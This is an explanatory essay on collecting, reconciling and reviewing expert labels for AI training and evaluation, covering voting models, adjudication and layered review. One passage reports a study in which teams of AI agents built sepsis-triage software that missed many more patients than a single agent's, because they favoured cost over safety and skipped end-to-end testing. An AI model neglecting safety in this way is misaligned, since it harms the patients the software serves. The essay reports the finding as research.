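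Sometimes the rule is clear but the case lacks a fact that the expert needs. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases whose prompts lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases whose only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity. Supplying the missing information may therefore help more than adding another physician, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Experts also need a way to decline to answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians rechecking disputed clinical scores could abstain when the record did not allow a calculation.

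### When experience produces skill

Experience produces skill only under certain conditions, yet developers often settle a disagreement by deferring to the more senior expert. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to define those conditions. They mostly agreed, although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who made good decisions under pressure.

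They concluded that intuitive skill needs a regular environment, in which the available cues reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen. It also needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later worked out which signs the nurses had noticed, and some of these were new to the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting has neither, and experts predicted events no better than newspaper readers.

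Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease and made the hunches seem correct.

A credential does not show that someone met these conditions for a particular task. It covers a whole profession, but a professional's skill varies from task to task, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be very good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting signs of fraud. Confidence is no better a guide, because people feel sure when the information fits together, even if it is flimsy.

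Physicians who grade AI outputs rarely find out whether their grades were right, so their skill at grading has to come from clinical practice. That skill carries over only if the grading task resembles work in which they saw the results. A developer can test whether it carries over by including cases with known outcomes, such as scans with a later biopsy result.

Even skilled experts are inconsistent. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models contained no extra medical knowledge, but they applied each clinician's weighting consistently.

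### Counting and weighting votes

Majority voting is the usual way to settle a disagreement. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Most of those that settled disagreements used a majority vote, and only three datasets used a statistical model of the judges.

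Voting works well when judges are about equally good and make different mistakes, but badly when one judge is much better than the others. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, two generalist raters are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when both raters are right (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), or when exactly one of them is right and the expert is too (0.48 × 0.9 = 0.432). The total is 79.2%, so adding the two raters lowers accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. They wrongly overrule the expert on 14.4% of items and rightly do so on only 3.6%.

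Weighting the votes solves this. If the two possible verdicts are equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds of the verdict it supports by p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy. For the expert this is 9, and for each rater it is 1.5. When both raters oppose the expert, the odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, in the expert's favour. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each vote is

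weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The expert's weight is 2.20 and each rater's is 0.41. Two raters together have a weight of only 0.81, so the votes the developer paid them for never change the result, and accuracy returns to 90%. It would take six raters, all in agreement, to overrule the expert.

Raters can also replace the expert if there are enough of them. If three independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such raters is right about 75% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 41. Whether 41 raters are cheaper than one expert depends on their pay, but the 90% figure also assumes that all 41 make unrelated mistakes.

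Raters with similar training rarely make independent errors. Suppose a shared misconception makes every rater wrong on 20% of items, and each is right 75% of the time on the rest. Each rater's overall accuracy is 60% (0.8 × 0.75), but adding raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. Raters who all know the bicarbonate formula but not the danger of rapid correction will approve the 780 mEq dose, however many of them there are. Experts who learned from the same textbooks can share misconceptions too.

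### Estimating reliability without reference labels

To weight votes, a developer needs to know how accurate each judge is, which normally requires reference labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate error rates without such labels. Its example is patient records, in which different observers may enter different answers and nobody knows the true answer.

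*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) illustrates the method with anaesthetists who rate patients' health. The model assumes that each patient has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each anaesthetist has an error matrix. This table gives probabilities, such as the chance that the anaesthetist gives a 2 to a patient whose true class is 3.

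A computer can use majority votes as provisional labels to estimate each anaesthetist's error matrix. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for each patient, giving more weight to the anaesthetists who now appear reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The patterns of agreement make this possible. In the voting example, the expert agrees with each rater on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the two raters agree with each other on only 52%. A developer can observe these rates without knowing any correct answer. Define a judge's margin over guessing as m = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for the expert and 0.2 for each rater. If errors are independent and equally common for both verdicts, then for any two judges

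2 × agreement − 1 = m₁ × m₂

The left side is 0.16 for the expert paired with either rater and 0.04 for the two raters paired with each other. The expert's margin is therefore √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%. The margin could also be −0.8, so the developer has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

The same calculation fails when the two raters share every misconception and always give the same verdict. They then agree with each other on 100% of items and still agree with the expert on 58%. The formula counts the raters' shared errors as evidence of reliability, so it estimates each rater's accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 58%. Weights based on these estimates would give the expert's verdicts no influence, even though the expert is the only judge worth listening to.

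Adding judges does not necessarily make the combined judgment more accurate. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied groups of language models used as judges, which often share training data and therefore mistakes. They proved that a method that assumes the judges err independently can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added, even if every judge is better than chance. In their examples, a method that also models how the judges' votes depend on one another can avoid these errors if it learns that dependence correctly.

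Dawid and Skene's method can clearly beat majority voting when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. When annotators missed one class more often than the other and each item had three labels, the method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. Without the two bad annotators, the method's lead was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

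The method also needs enough ratings per judge. Pullin and colleagues point out that the usual calculation often produces error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. *AGORA* (2026) argues that the method also fits poorly when quality is a matter of degree, because it sorts items into separate classes. Most importantly for experts, the method assumes that every item has one true class. If a minority of cardiologists follow a different but respectable school of thought, it will count their opinion as error.

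### How specialists adjudicated retinal images

Unlike a vote, adjudication uses the experts' reasons. The best-known comparison of the two in machine learning is a 2017 study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The earliest sign may be a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

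Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a model on more than 1.6 million images with unadjudicated grades. Three retina specialists adjudicated another 3,737 images, which the researchers used to tune the model's design and settings. The specialists also adjudicated a separate test set, of which 1,813 images were clear enough to grade fully. Each specialist first graded every image independently. The three then reviewed the images they disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

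Measured against that consensus, the three specialists initially caught only 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of the images with moderate or worse disease (their sensitivity). They rarely raised false alarms, correctly grading about 99% of the other images as below that level. Taking the majority grade raised sensitivity to 88.1%, close to the 86.7% expected if the specialists' errors were independent. The majority still missed 25 of 210 cases, and in 22 of those it had seen no disease at all.

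Adjudication changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 images, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. Mostly upward changes would be expected if specialists had overlooked faint signs. Three ophthalmologists who had not taken part in the adjudication showed the same pattern. Their majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 images, and a retina specialist attributed 36% of these differences to missed microaneurysms and another 20% to confusion between disease and artefacts such as dust on the lens.

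The discussions also showed that the three specialists had started with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began, for example when an image of the central retina showed many haemorrhages. The published scale did not settle such cases. Many of their disagreements disappeared after they agreed on more precise definitions within that scale.

They found a similar problem with macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. The protocol for the test set was to count fatty deposits within one disc diameter (the width of the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye) of the centre, but some specialists had been counting those within two. The group reassessed every image that might be affected, but the tuning set kept the wider definition. Without the discussion, the researchers might have thought the specialists differed in skill when they were following different rules.

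The final model did much better than its predecessor. For moderate or worse disease, the area under the curve (AUC) against the adjudicated standard rose from 0.942 to 0.986. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased image than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Adjudication doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the new model also used images of 779 × 779 pixels instead of 299 × 299, a newer architecture and more training data. Raising the resolution alone brought the AUC to 0.960. Krause and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model without the adjudicated tuning set, so nobody knows how much that set contributed.

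Adjudication probably contributed by showing which changes were worth making. A microaneurysm may fill less than one pixel in the smaller images and about seven in the larger ones. But of the 125 test images that adjudication graded as mild, the specialists' majority had labelled 58 as healthy. A model that learned to detect microaneurysms would have been marked wrong on many of those images if it were scored against the majority labels. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated labels but barely raised it against majority labels. For moderate or worse disease, majority labels showed the benefit of resolution just as well as adjudicated ones.

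The adjudicated tuning set was 0.22% the size of the training set, so a small amount of expert discussion could guide a very large training run. The specialists said they had been more precise than in everyday practice, so their consensus was a stricter standard than the one normally applied to patients.

### Repairing the guideline before the experts start

Krause's specialists found the gaps in their definitions after grading, and had to go back over images. A developer can find many such gaps earlier. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work, describes how.

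Before any expert labels anything, a language model drafts the guideline from the task definition, the possible labels and known difficult cases. A person then revises the draft against a checklist of common faults. Finally, a model checks the revision for remaining faults, using a few worked examples.

The checklist comes from *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024), in which Ruan, Wang and Wan found at least one fault in 77% of the guidelines they studied. The faults include ambiguous definitions, rating scales with undefined points, missing rules for edge cases and assumptions about what annotators already know. They also include ethical oversights and wording that favours certain results, which Chen and colleagues would not trust a model alone to catch.

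The experts then label a small calibration batch that includes varied and difficult cases. They work independently, compare their answers and update the guideline before labelling the full set. Afterwards the developer measures agreement and returns only the disputed items for discussion. A neutral expert, chosen in advance, settles any deadlock, so that the result doesn't go to whoever argues longest. The developer uses the reconciled labels, rather than majority votes, as the reference.

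Experts have to label independently before they discuss the cases. If one expert speaks first, the others may follow, and the developer can no longer measure how far they agreed. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating specialists as interchangeable, because a cardiologist and an oncologist may disagree simply because one of them is outside their field. They base this workflow on experience, not on an experiment comparing it with alternatives. Still, it makes sense to correct the labelling instructions early, since a faulty sentence takes minutes to fix in a draft but many expert hours once it has shaped a thousand labels.

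Experts may reach a hard case before they have a good rule for it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts who could not agree on a case set it aside and returned to it when later work had made the guidelines clearer. This avoids making a decision that the next version of the rule would overturn.

### Does consensus erase legitimate disagreement?

All these methods produce a single label, which critics say can hide a disagreement that users should know about. If 62 of 100 annotators choose one answer and 38 choose another, a model trained on the majority label is trained as if all 100 had agreed.

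*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured what is lost by training a model on the majority label instead of the full spread of annotators' answers. For each pair of sentences in the data, 100 people judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy was about the same, at 76.9% with the majority label and 77.8% with the full spread. But the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.487 to 0.643 with the full spread. Making the model slightly less certain about every item, which needs no extra annotation, did not produce this gain, because it adds no information about which items people dispute.

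The objection is therefore right about what a single label can lose, but its remedy is expensive. In Kohli's experiment, capturing most of the information about which items were contested took roughly 20 to 50 annotators per item. Hiring even 20 cardiologists for every question is impractical. With two or three experts, a developer can learn little from how they split, and their reasons matter more.

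Adjudication can also protect minority opinions better than voting does. Krause's specialists discussed only images on which at least one of them had disagreed, so all 113 changes to the majority grade began with a dissent. A vote would have overruled those dissents, many of which pointed to real disease.

The danger is greater when experts keep discussing until someone gives in, or when a neutral expert breaks a deadlock over a real difference of opinion. The neutral expert then adds a third opinion, which is recorded as the correct answer. A developer can avoid this by keeping each expert's original verdict and reasons alongside the reconciled label, and by allowing "both are acceptable" as an outcome.

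Before using that outcome, the developer should rule out the other causes. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) treats disagreements that remain after a pilot and a revised guideline as real differences. Its evidence is that all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence because an ambiguous rule usually has two readings, so it would split five people into two groups rather than five. A better test is to ask each expert to state the other's position and say whether a competent colleague could hold it. When specialists disagree about contested texts, as they did in the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, they will often say yes.

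A developer can handle two acceptable views differently in training and in testing. A training rubric can give full credit for either treatment, or require the response to explain the choice between them. For a test set, the developer can report scores on contested items separately, so that a model does not lose points because its answer matches one physician's view and not another's. In both cases, the developer should not count the 780 mEq dose as an acceptable view, because no clinician would defend it after a second look.

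## How successive review layers weaken a judgment

Several people often review an expert's label before a model trains on it. A data company's quality team may edit it, a project lead may approve it, and the developer may check it again. Unlike voters, who judge in parallel, these reviewers act in turn, so each can undo what an earlier one did. Although a reviewer who finds nothing wrong changes nothing, adding a layer of review can still overturn correct verdicts, keep the expert from seeing errors, lead everyone to check less carefully, or remove the reasons that made a verdict useful.

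### When a reviewer can overrule the expert

Suppose a share q of labels is right when a review layer receives them. The reviewer spoils right labels at rate a and repairs wrong ones at rate b. Afterwards, the share of right labels is

new share = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

If an expert gets 900 of 1,000 labels right, a reviewer who makes 5% of the right labels wrong and corrects 20% of the wrong ones will introduce 45 errors and fix 20, leaving 875 right. A second layer of review with the same rates leaves about 856 right, and a third leaves about 842. Accuracy falls because there are initially nine times as many right labels as wrong ones, while the reviewer is only four times as likely to correct a wrong label as to change a right one.

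Review raises the share only if (1 − q)b is larger than qa, which means that

b/a > q/(1 − q)

The more accurate an expert's labels are, the harder it is for anyone else to improve them by editing. If 60% of the labels are right, b must be more than 1.5 times a for editing to improve them overall. The ratio must exceed 9 if 90% are right, and 19 if 95% are.

With more layers, the share of correct labels approaches b/(a + b), which is 80% in the example. This limit doesn't depend on q, so the accuracy of labels from a generalist rater who is right 60% of the time would rise towards the same 80%. Each layer multiplies the difference in accuracy between the two sets of labels by 1 − a − b, or 0.75, so after three layers the 30-point lead that the developer paid an expert for shrinks to less than 13 points.

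The formula assumes that every layer has the same rates, but the repair rate probably falls with each layer. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), which models repeated factory inspection, describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect defects less well at each successive stage. An effective layer therefore makes the next one harder to justify, because it raises the required ratio and leaves errors that reviewers are less likely to find.

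A developer can prevent most of this loss by letting less expert reviewers query or escalate a verdict but allowing only the expert to change it. In the example, the reviewer would send back the 65 labels that they would otherwise have changed. Suppose the expert rechecks them, wrongly reverses 2 of the 45 right verdicts and corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The set then has 910 right labels instead of 875.

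Reviewers with less expertise can improve poor work directly. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) asked 55 people, most of them trainees, to check another inspector's reports on ultrasonic images of copper canister parts for spent nuclear fuel. The reports contained 13 planted errors, which made about a third of the work wrong. At that error rate, b only has to be more than twice a for review to help. After the checks, the reports had fewer missed defects and fewer false alarms, but as many wrong measurements.

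A developer can find out which situation applies by adding items with trusted reference labels to a reviewer's queue, some with the right verdict attached and some with a wrong one. The reviewer's changes give estimates of a and b. The test needs many items with the right verdict attached, because whether the layer helps can depend on whether the spoiling rate is 1% or 3%, and 50 items are too few to distinguish those rates.

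### What screening keeps from the expert

To save expert time, a developer may ask cheaper reviewers or a model to flag suspicious items and send only those to the expert. The expert then cannot correct errors that nobody flagged. If the screeners flag 21 of 100 errors, even a perfect expert can confirm only those 21, and the other 79 enter the dataset as correct.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studies how many errors a first reading misses. Its dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 wrote 401 of the answers, and GPT-4.1, prompted to insert a factual error, wrote the other 140. The researchers divided the answers at line breaks and focused on 1,741 sections that every annotator who read them agreed contained a claim.

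The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. On 402 of the sections, they disagreed about whether there was an error. They agreed on the rest, but found an error in only six of those.

GPT-5 then read the sections as an LLM judge and flagged 389 that no annotator had flagged. Cecil and Freedman added these to the 402 disputed sections, along with 35 where everyone seemed to have missed a planted error and 8 that the annotators had flagged but GPT-5 had not. This made a pool of 834 sections for adjudication.

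At least one medical expert and one fact-checker judged each section. The 21 medical experts, recruited online as general practitioners, answered from what they already knew and could say they needed to do research. The 156 fact-checkers had to look for published evidence.

Cecil and Freedman built a reference by combining the adjudicated verdicts with the first-pass labels on undisputed sections. Measured against the reference with medical adjudication, a single first-pass annotator found 21% of the errors (recall), and 87% of the errors they marked were also in the reference (precision). GPT-5 had a recall of 71% and a precision of 90%. It found many errors that people had overlooked, but missed some that annotators had caught.

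If the unanimous first-pass labels had served as the reference without adjudication, GPT-5's precision would have been 2%, because almost everything it found would have counted as a false alarm. A developer who relied on those labels would have rejected the better detector because it found errors that the annotators had missed.

On the first pass, the medical professionals had the lowest recall of the three groups, at 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The groups read different sections, which were not assigned at random, so these figures don't reliably rank the groups. The medical professionals may have missed more because they could rely on memory, while the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer. Someone who knows a field can still miss one wrong phrase in a long, mostly correct answer.

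The medical adjudicators agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. Two of them judged each of 114 sections and gave the same verdict on 92, or 81%. But about 89% of their verdicts reported an error, and two people reporting errors at random at that rate would agree about 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27.

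### How the choice of sections affects these figures

About half of the 1,741 sections never reached an adjudicator, because neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had given a reason to send them. The reference treats nearly all of these as correct. If some contain errors, both the annotators and GPT-5 have lower recall than the study reports.

The method also favours the detectors that helped to choose the sections. The reference could include errors that GPT-5 found, but not errors that only some other model would have found. To test this, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times, and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times with the same prompt. They did not adjudicate what the new runs flagged.

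| Who looked for errors | Recall with medical adjudication | Recall with fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| A single first-pass annotator | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5, the run that helped to choose the sections | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5, median of nine new runs | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 59% | 65% |

The models' advantage shrinks in the new runs but remains large. It therefore does not come mainly from GPT-5's part in choosing the sections.

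The definition of an error also widened between the stages. Under the first-pass instructions, annotators did not need to verify references, but the medical adjudicators could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Of the sections where the adjudicators confirmed an error, about a fifth had a comment about a citation, and a similar share had one about missing information. Some of the errors counted as missed were therefore outside the annotators' task.

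The adjudicators also read the comments of the annotators and GPT-5. Medical experts who saw no error, or needed to do research, then had to judge the section again, assuming the comments were correct. Experts who had already found an error were not asked to reconsider, although they could go back and revise their answers. The procedure therefore pushed verdicts mostly towards "error". The share of "error" verdicts rose from 65% to 85% after the experts read the comments.

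Finally, the low agreement applies to sections that someone had reason to doubt. Nobody knows how well the adjudicators would agree on a random sample, which would include many plainly correct sections. The 21% is therefore not a general rate at which annotators find medical errors. But the first pass clearly missed a lot. Before considering the comments, the medical experts found errors in 65% of cases and considered more than half of those errors major.

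The same pattern appeared in MedExpert, an older set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that MedExpert's annotators had left unmarked, and medical adjudicators confirmed an error in 51 of them. Cecil and Freedman used a broader definition of error than MedExpert did, so this does not show that the original annotators broke their rules.

Screening misses fewer errors when the expert sees every item that any of several different screeners flagged. Requiring two screeners to agree before an item reaches the expert misses more, and in MDHJudgments it would have hidden most of the errors from the expert. Even several screeners will miss some errors, so the expert should also see some randomly chosen items that nobody flagged.

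### Checking less because someone else will check

If two reviewers each catch eight of every nine errors, and they miss errors independently, only one error in 81 escapes both. This assumes that each works as hard as they would alone, but people often put less effort into shared tasks, a tendency psychologists call social loafing.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, these teams did no better than one person.

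A drop of that size can cancel the benefit of a second checker. If two people would each find eight of nine errors working alone, but each finds 25% fewer when working as a pair, each finds six. Each then misses a third of the errors and both miss a ninth, so together they find eight of nine, as many as one person working alone.

Other participants shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. A developer can apply this by recording which reviewer approved each label, checking some approvals against reference labels, and giving each reviewer their own results.

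In those experiments, two people monitored the same system, but label reviewers usually work one after another. Bertović tested that arrangement and found that people were no less careful. In the first experiment, 29 people searched 20 ultrasonic images for 37 defect signals. Each did the task twice, once believing they worked alone and once believing a partner would repeat it afterwards. They did equally well both times, each missing about one signal and measuring five or six wrongly.

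In the second experiment, the one with planted errors, Bertović told some of the checkers that the first inspector had long experience in ultrasonic testing and told the others nothing. This made no measurable difference to how well they checked.

The supposed expert made so many errors that they probably cancelled the effect of the praise. In both groups, the checkers rated their own work above the expert's, and people who doubt a partner often work harder to compensate. Bertović cites an earlier experiment in which people checking transcripts made more errors when they believed their partner or system was reliable. Reviewing good expert labels is closer to that situation, because hundreds of correct verdicts in a row give the reviewer good reason to relax. The inspection experiment shows that checkers can stay alert when the first inspector is visibly poor, but it doesn't show that they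 do when errors are rare.

*The Two-Inspector Problem* is also more favourable to review. In its model, inspectors must distinguish defects from noise and tend to be cautious about reporting defects. Two inspectors did better than one, and better inspectors gave better results. How the model combined the two verdicts changed performance by only 5–10%. But the model gave each inspector the best possible balance of rewards and penalties for right and wrong decisions. Reviewers who expect no feedback on their own work are unlikely to have such incentives.

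### Seeing the first verdict

In many hospitals, a second nurse must check the dose of certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice. Only three were of good quality. Of these, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

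"Double-checking" can mean either an independent check or a primed one, which is part of the difficulty. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, recommends calling a check independent only if the first nurse shares no results or expectations and the second verifies every detail against the original order. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows what the first one found. A nurse who hears "that's 5 millilitres, isn't it?" confirms the number instead of working it out.

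Westbrook, Li and colleagues found that nurses almost always did the double-checks their hospital required, but rarely did them independently. Primed checks, in which one nurse shares information that could influence the other's check, did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a single nurse checking. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. When nurses double-checked without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The second check may not be the cause, since nurses who volunteer for one may be more careful or less rushed.

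Independent checks are more promising. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, experienced nurses found significantly more errors with independent double-checks than when they checked alone, but nurses overwhelmingly reported that such checks were not feasible on busy wards. They are easier to arrange for AI outputs, because the two experts don't need to work in the same place or at the same time. The developer only has to hide the first expert's verdict until the second has entered theirs.

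A blinded second opinion takes longer than a quick look at the first verdict, because the second expert has to do the whole task. Suppose a full judgment takes five minutes and approving someone else's takes one. Approving 1,000 labels then takes almost 17 hours, enough time for 200 independent judgments. If the approvals are mostly a formality, as the primed checks on the wards seem to have been, the 200 judgments are a better use of that time. The developer can also use them to measure how often experts agree, which isn't possible with approvals.

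### When nobody is in charge of the result

Layered review can also fail when each reviewer does their own part well but nobody looks at the whole. One reviewer may approve the arithmetic in the bicarbonate calculation and another may approve the tone, while neither considers whether 780 mEq is a safe dose.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure among AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers asked either one agent or a team to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

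In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close this gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. Coders could not finish a task without approval, and the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap either.

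Appointing one coder as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. Averaged across the five models, having a lead increased the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team, although the benefit was uneven on two of them. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements, which increased the share by 32 points.

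Transcripts of the runs suggest reasons for the gap between single agents and teams. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to repair it if they noticed. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gaps were smaller, and these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

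The experiments used only Claude models, and they tested agents building software, not people reviewing labels. The results still give a reason to doubt that adding another reviewer, or reminding everyone that quality is their job, will make up for having no one responsible for the outcome. The lead could also change any part of the program. The equivalent for a set of expert labels is a person who can reopen any verdict and stop the release of the data.

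### Social pressure and missing reasons

Reviewers who discuss a case before forming their own view can influence one another. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Those who checked independently identified these trains more accurately than those who checked together.

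Bertović collects several explanations for such losses from earlier safety research. Colleagues of similar rank may avoid correcting one another out of courtesy. A checker who trusts a colleague may also miss an error in plain view because they don't expect one. Both effects can occur among reviewers who never meet, if each sees a respected name next to the verdict.

Formal rules do not always remove the pressure. For manual ultrasonic tests on the most critical parts of a German nuclear plant, the safety standard requires two independent inspections, one for the owner and one for the authority. The inspectors compare results only afterwards. Yet the profession is small, so they often know each other, and both have probably seen the results of earlier inspections. Practitioners told Bertović that in other industries, a supervisor usually checks only the reporting sheet. The supervisor can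 catch a missing entry this way, but not a defect the inspector never saw.

Adjudication by specialists shows that discussion is still useful after each person has recorded a verdict, provided they pass on their reasons. Suppose a clinician gives the 780 mEq answer 1 out of 5 and passes on only the score. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic, finds it correct and sees a clear explanation may raise the score to 4. If the clinician had written "corrects the whole deficit in four hours, which can harm the patient", the reviewer would know what to look up and would have to answer the objection before changing the score.

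A single score also doesn't show where an answer is wrong. In MDHJudgments, annotators rated each answer as a whole before marking its sections. The correlation between those ratings and the share of sections with errors was only −0.39. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible average rating had an error in at least one section. When an answer had only one or two sections and all of them had errors, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". A later reviewer who received only the overall rating would have had no reason to check these answers.

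A single score can also stand for verdicts that call for different actions. A clinician may give an answer 3 out of 5 because a dose is slightly high, because the patient's kidney function is missing from the question, or because the topic is outside their specialty. The first case calls for a correction, the second for more information, and the third for another expert. If the clinician passes on only the 3, the next reviewer cannot tell which action is needed.

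The comments in MDHJudgments let medical experts reach a verdict on nearly every section for which they had said they needed research, but a comment can be both persuasive and wrong. To limit this risk, the second expert should judge the case before reading the first expert's reasons, then record any change of mind separately. The developer can then see how many verdicts the reasons changed and check a sample of those changes.

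### An arrangement that protects the expert's verdict

*EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a review procedure that avoids several of these problems. The benchmark covers recruitment, not health records, and contains 8,336 Chinese-language test items on tasks such as deciding whether a résumé suits a job.

Software first checks each record for missing structure, values out of range, duplicates and fields that contradict each other. A language model then flags possible errors of meaning. Neither step requires expert time, and only the experts can accept or change a label.

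Three recruitment experts share the remaining work. The first reviews every item, whether or not the model flagged it. The second reviews items with missing evidence, an unclear source or a difficult judgment, and the third settles disagreements using the original documents. The experts can leave an item pending, and they do not conclude that a candidate lacks a skill just because the résumé does not mention it. They record the reason for every confirmed change and keep the earlier version. If they revise a rule, they review the affected items again.

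With this escalation, a mistake that the first expert makes confidently never reaches the second. Yang and colleagues partly address this problem with separate checks. Two annotators independently labelled 760 items, about 9% of the set. On the six tasks with fixed answer categories, their agreement before any discussion had an average kappa of 0.86. When judging whether a candidate suits a job, neither annotator saw the existing labels. In a final audit of 400 items, 395 were correct.

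Another editing layer could add little. With 395 correct labels for every 5 wrong ones, the override formula implies that a reviewer would improve the set only if the share of wrong labels they fixed was more than 79 times the share of correct labels they spoiled. Even a reviewer who fixed every error would make the set worse if they spoiled more than about 1.3% of the correct labels.

A developer who collects expert verdicts on 1,000 medical answers could adapt this procedure as follows:

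1. Software checks the form of each item, including missing fields, duplicates and units that do not match. It returns faulty items to whoever prepared them, before an expert spends time on them.
2. One expert judges every answer without seeing anyone else's opinion and gives a reason in a sentence or two. "Cannot judge" and "information missing" are allowed verdicts. At five minutes each, this takes about 83 hours.
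3. A second expert judges a random 100 answers without seeing the first verdicts, which takes another 8 hours. Both know that they will receive their own results.
4. Anyone else who handles the data, including an LLM judge, may attach a query to a verdict but may not change it. The first expert answers the query, and a disagreement between experts goes to adjudication.
5. One named person with training in the field owns the finished set. This owner reads some complete items as well as the disputed ones, and can reopen a verdict or hold back the release.

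The owner can use the blinded sample to decide where any remaining expert time should go. If there are four differences in 100 and they turn out to be slips, they only need correcting. If there are 25 and most concern one rule, the owner should clarify that rule and get new verdicts on the affected answers rather than add another reviewer.

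## Choosing which cases an expert should see

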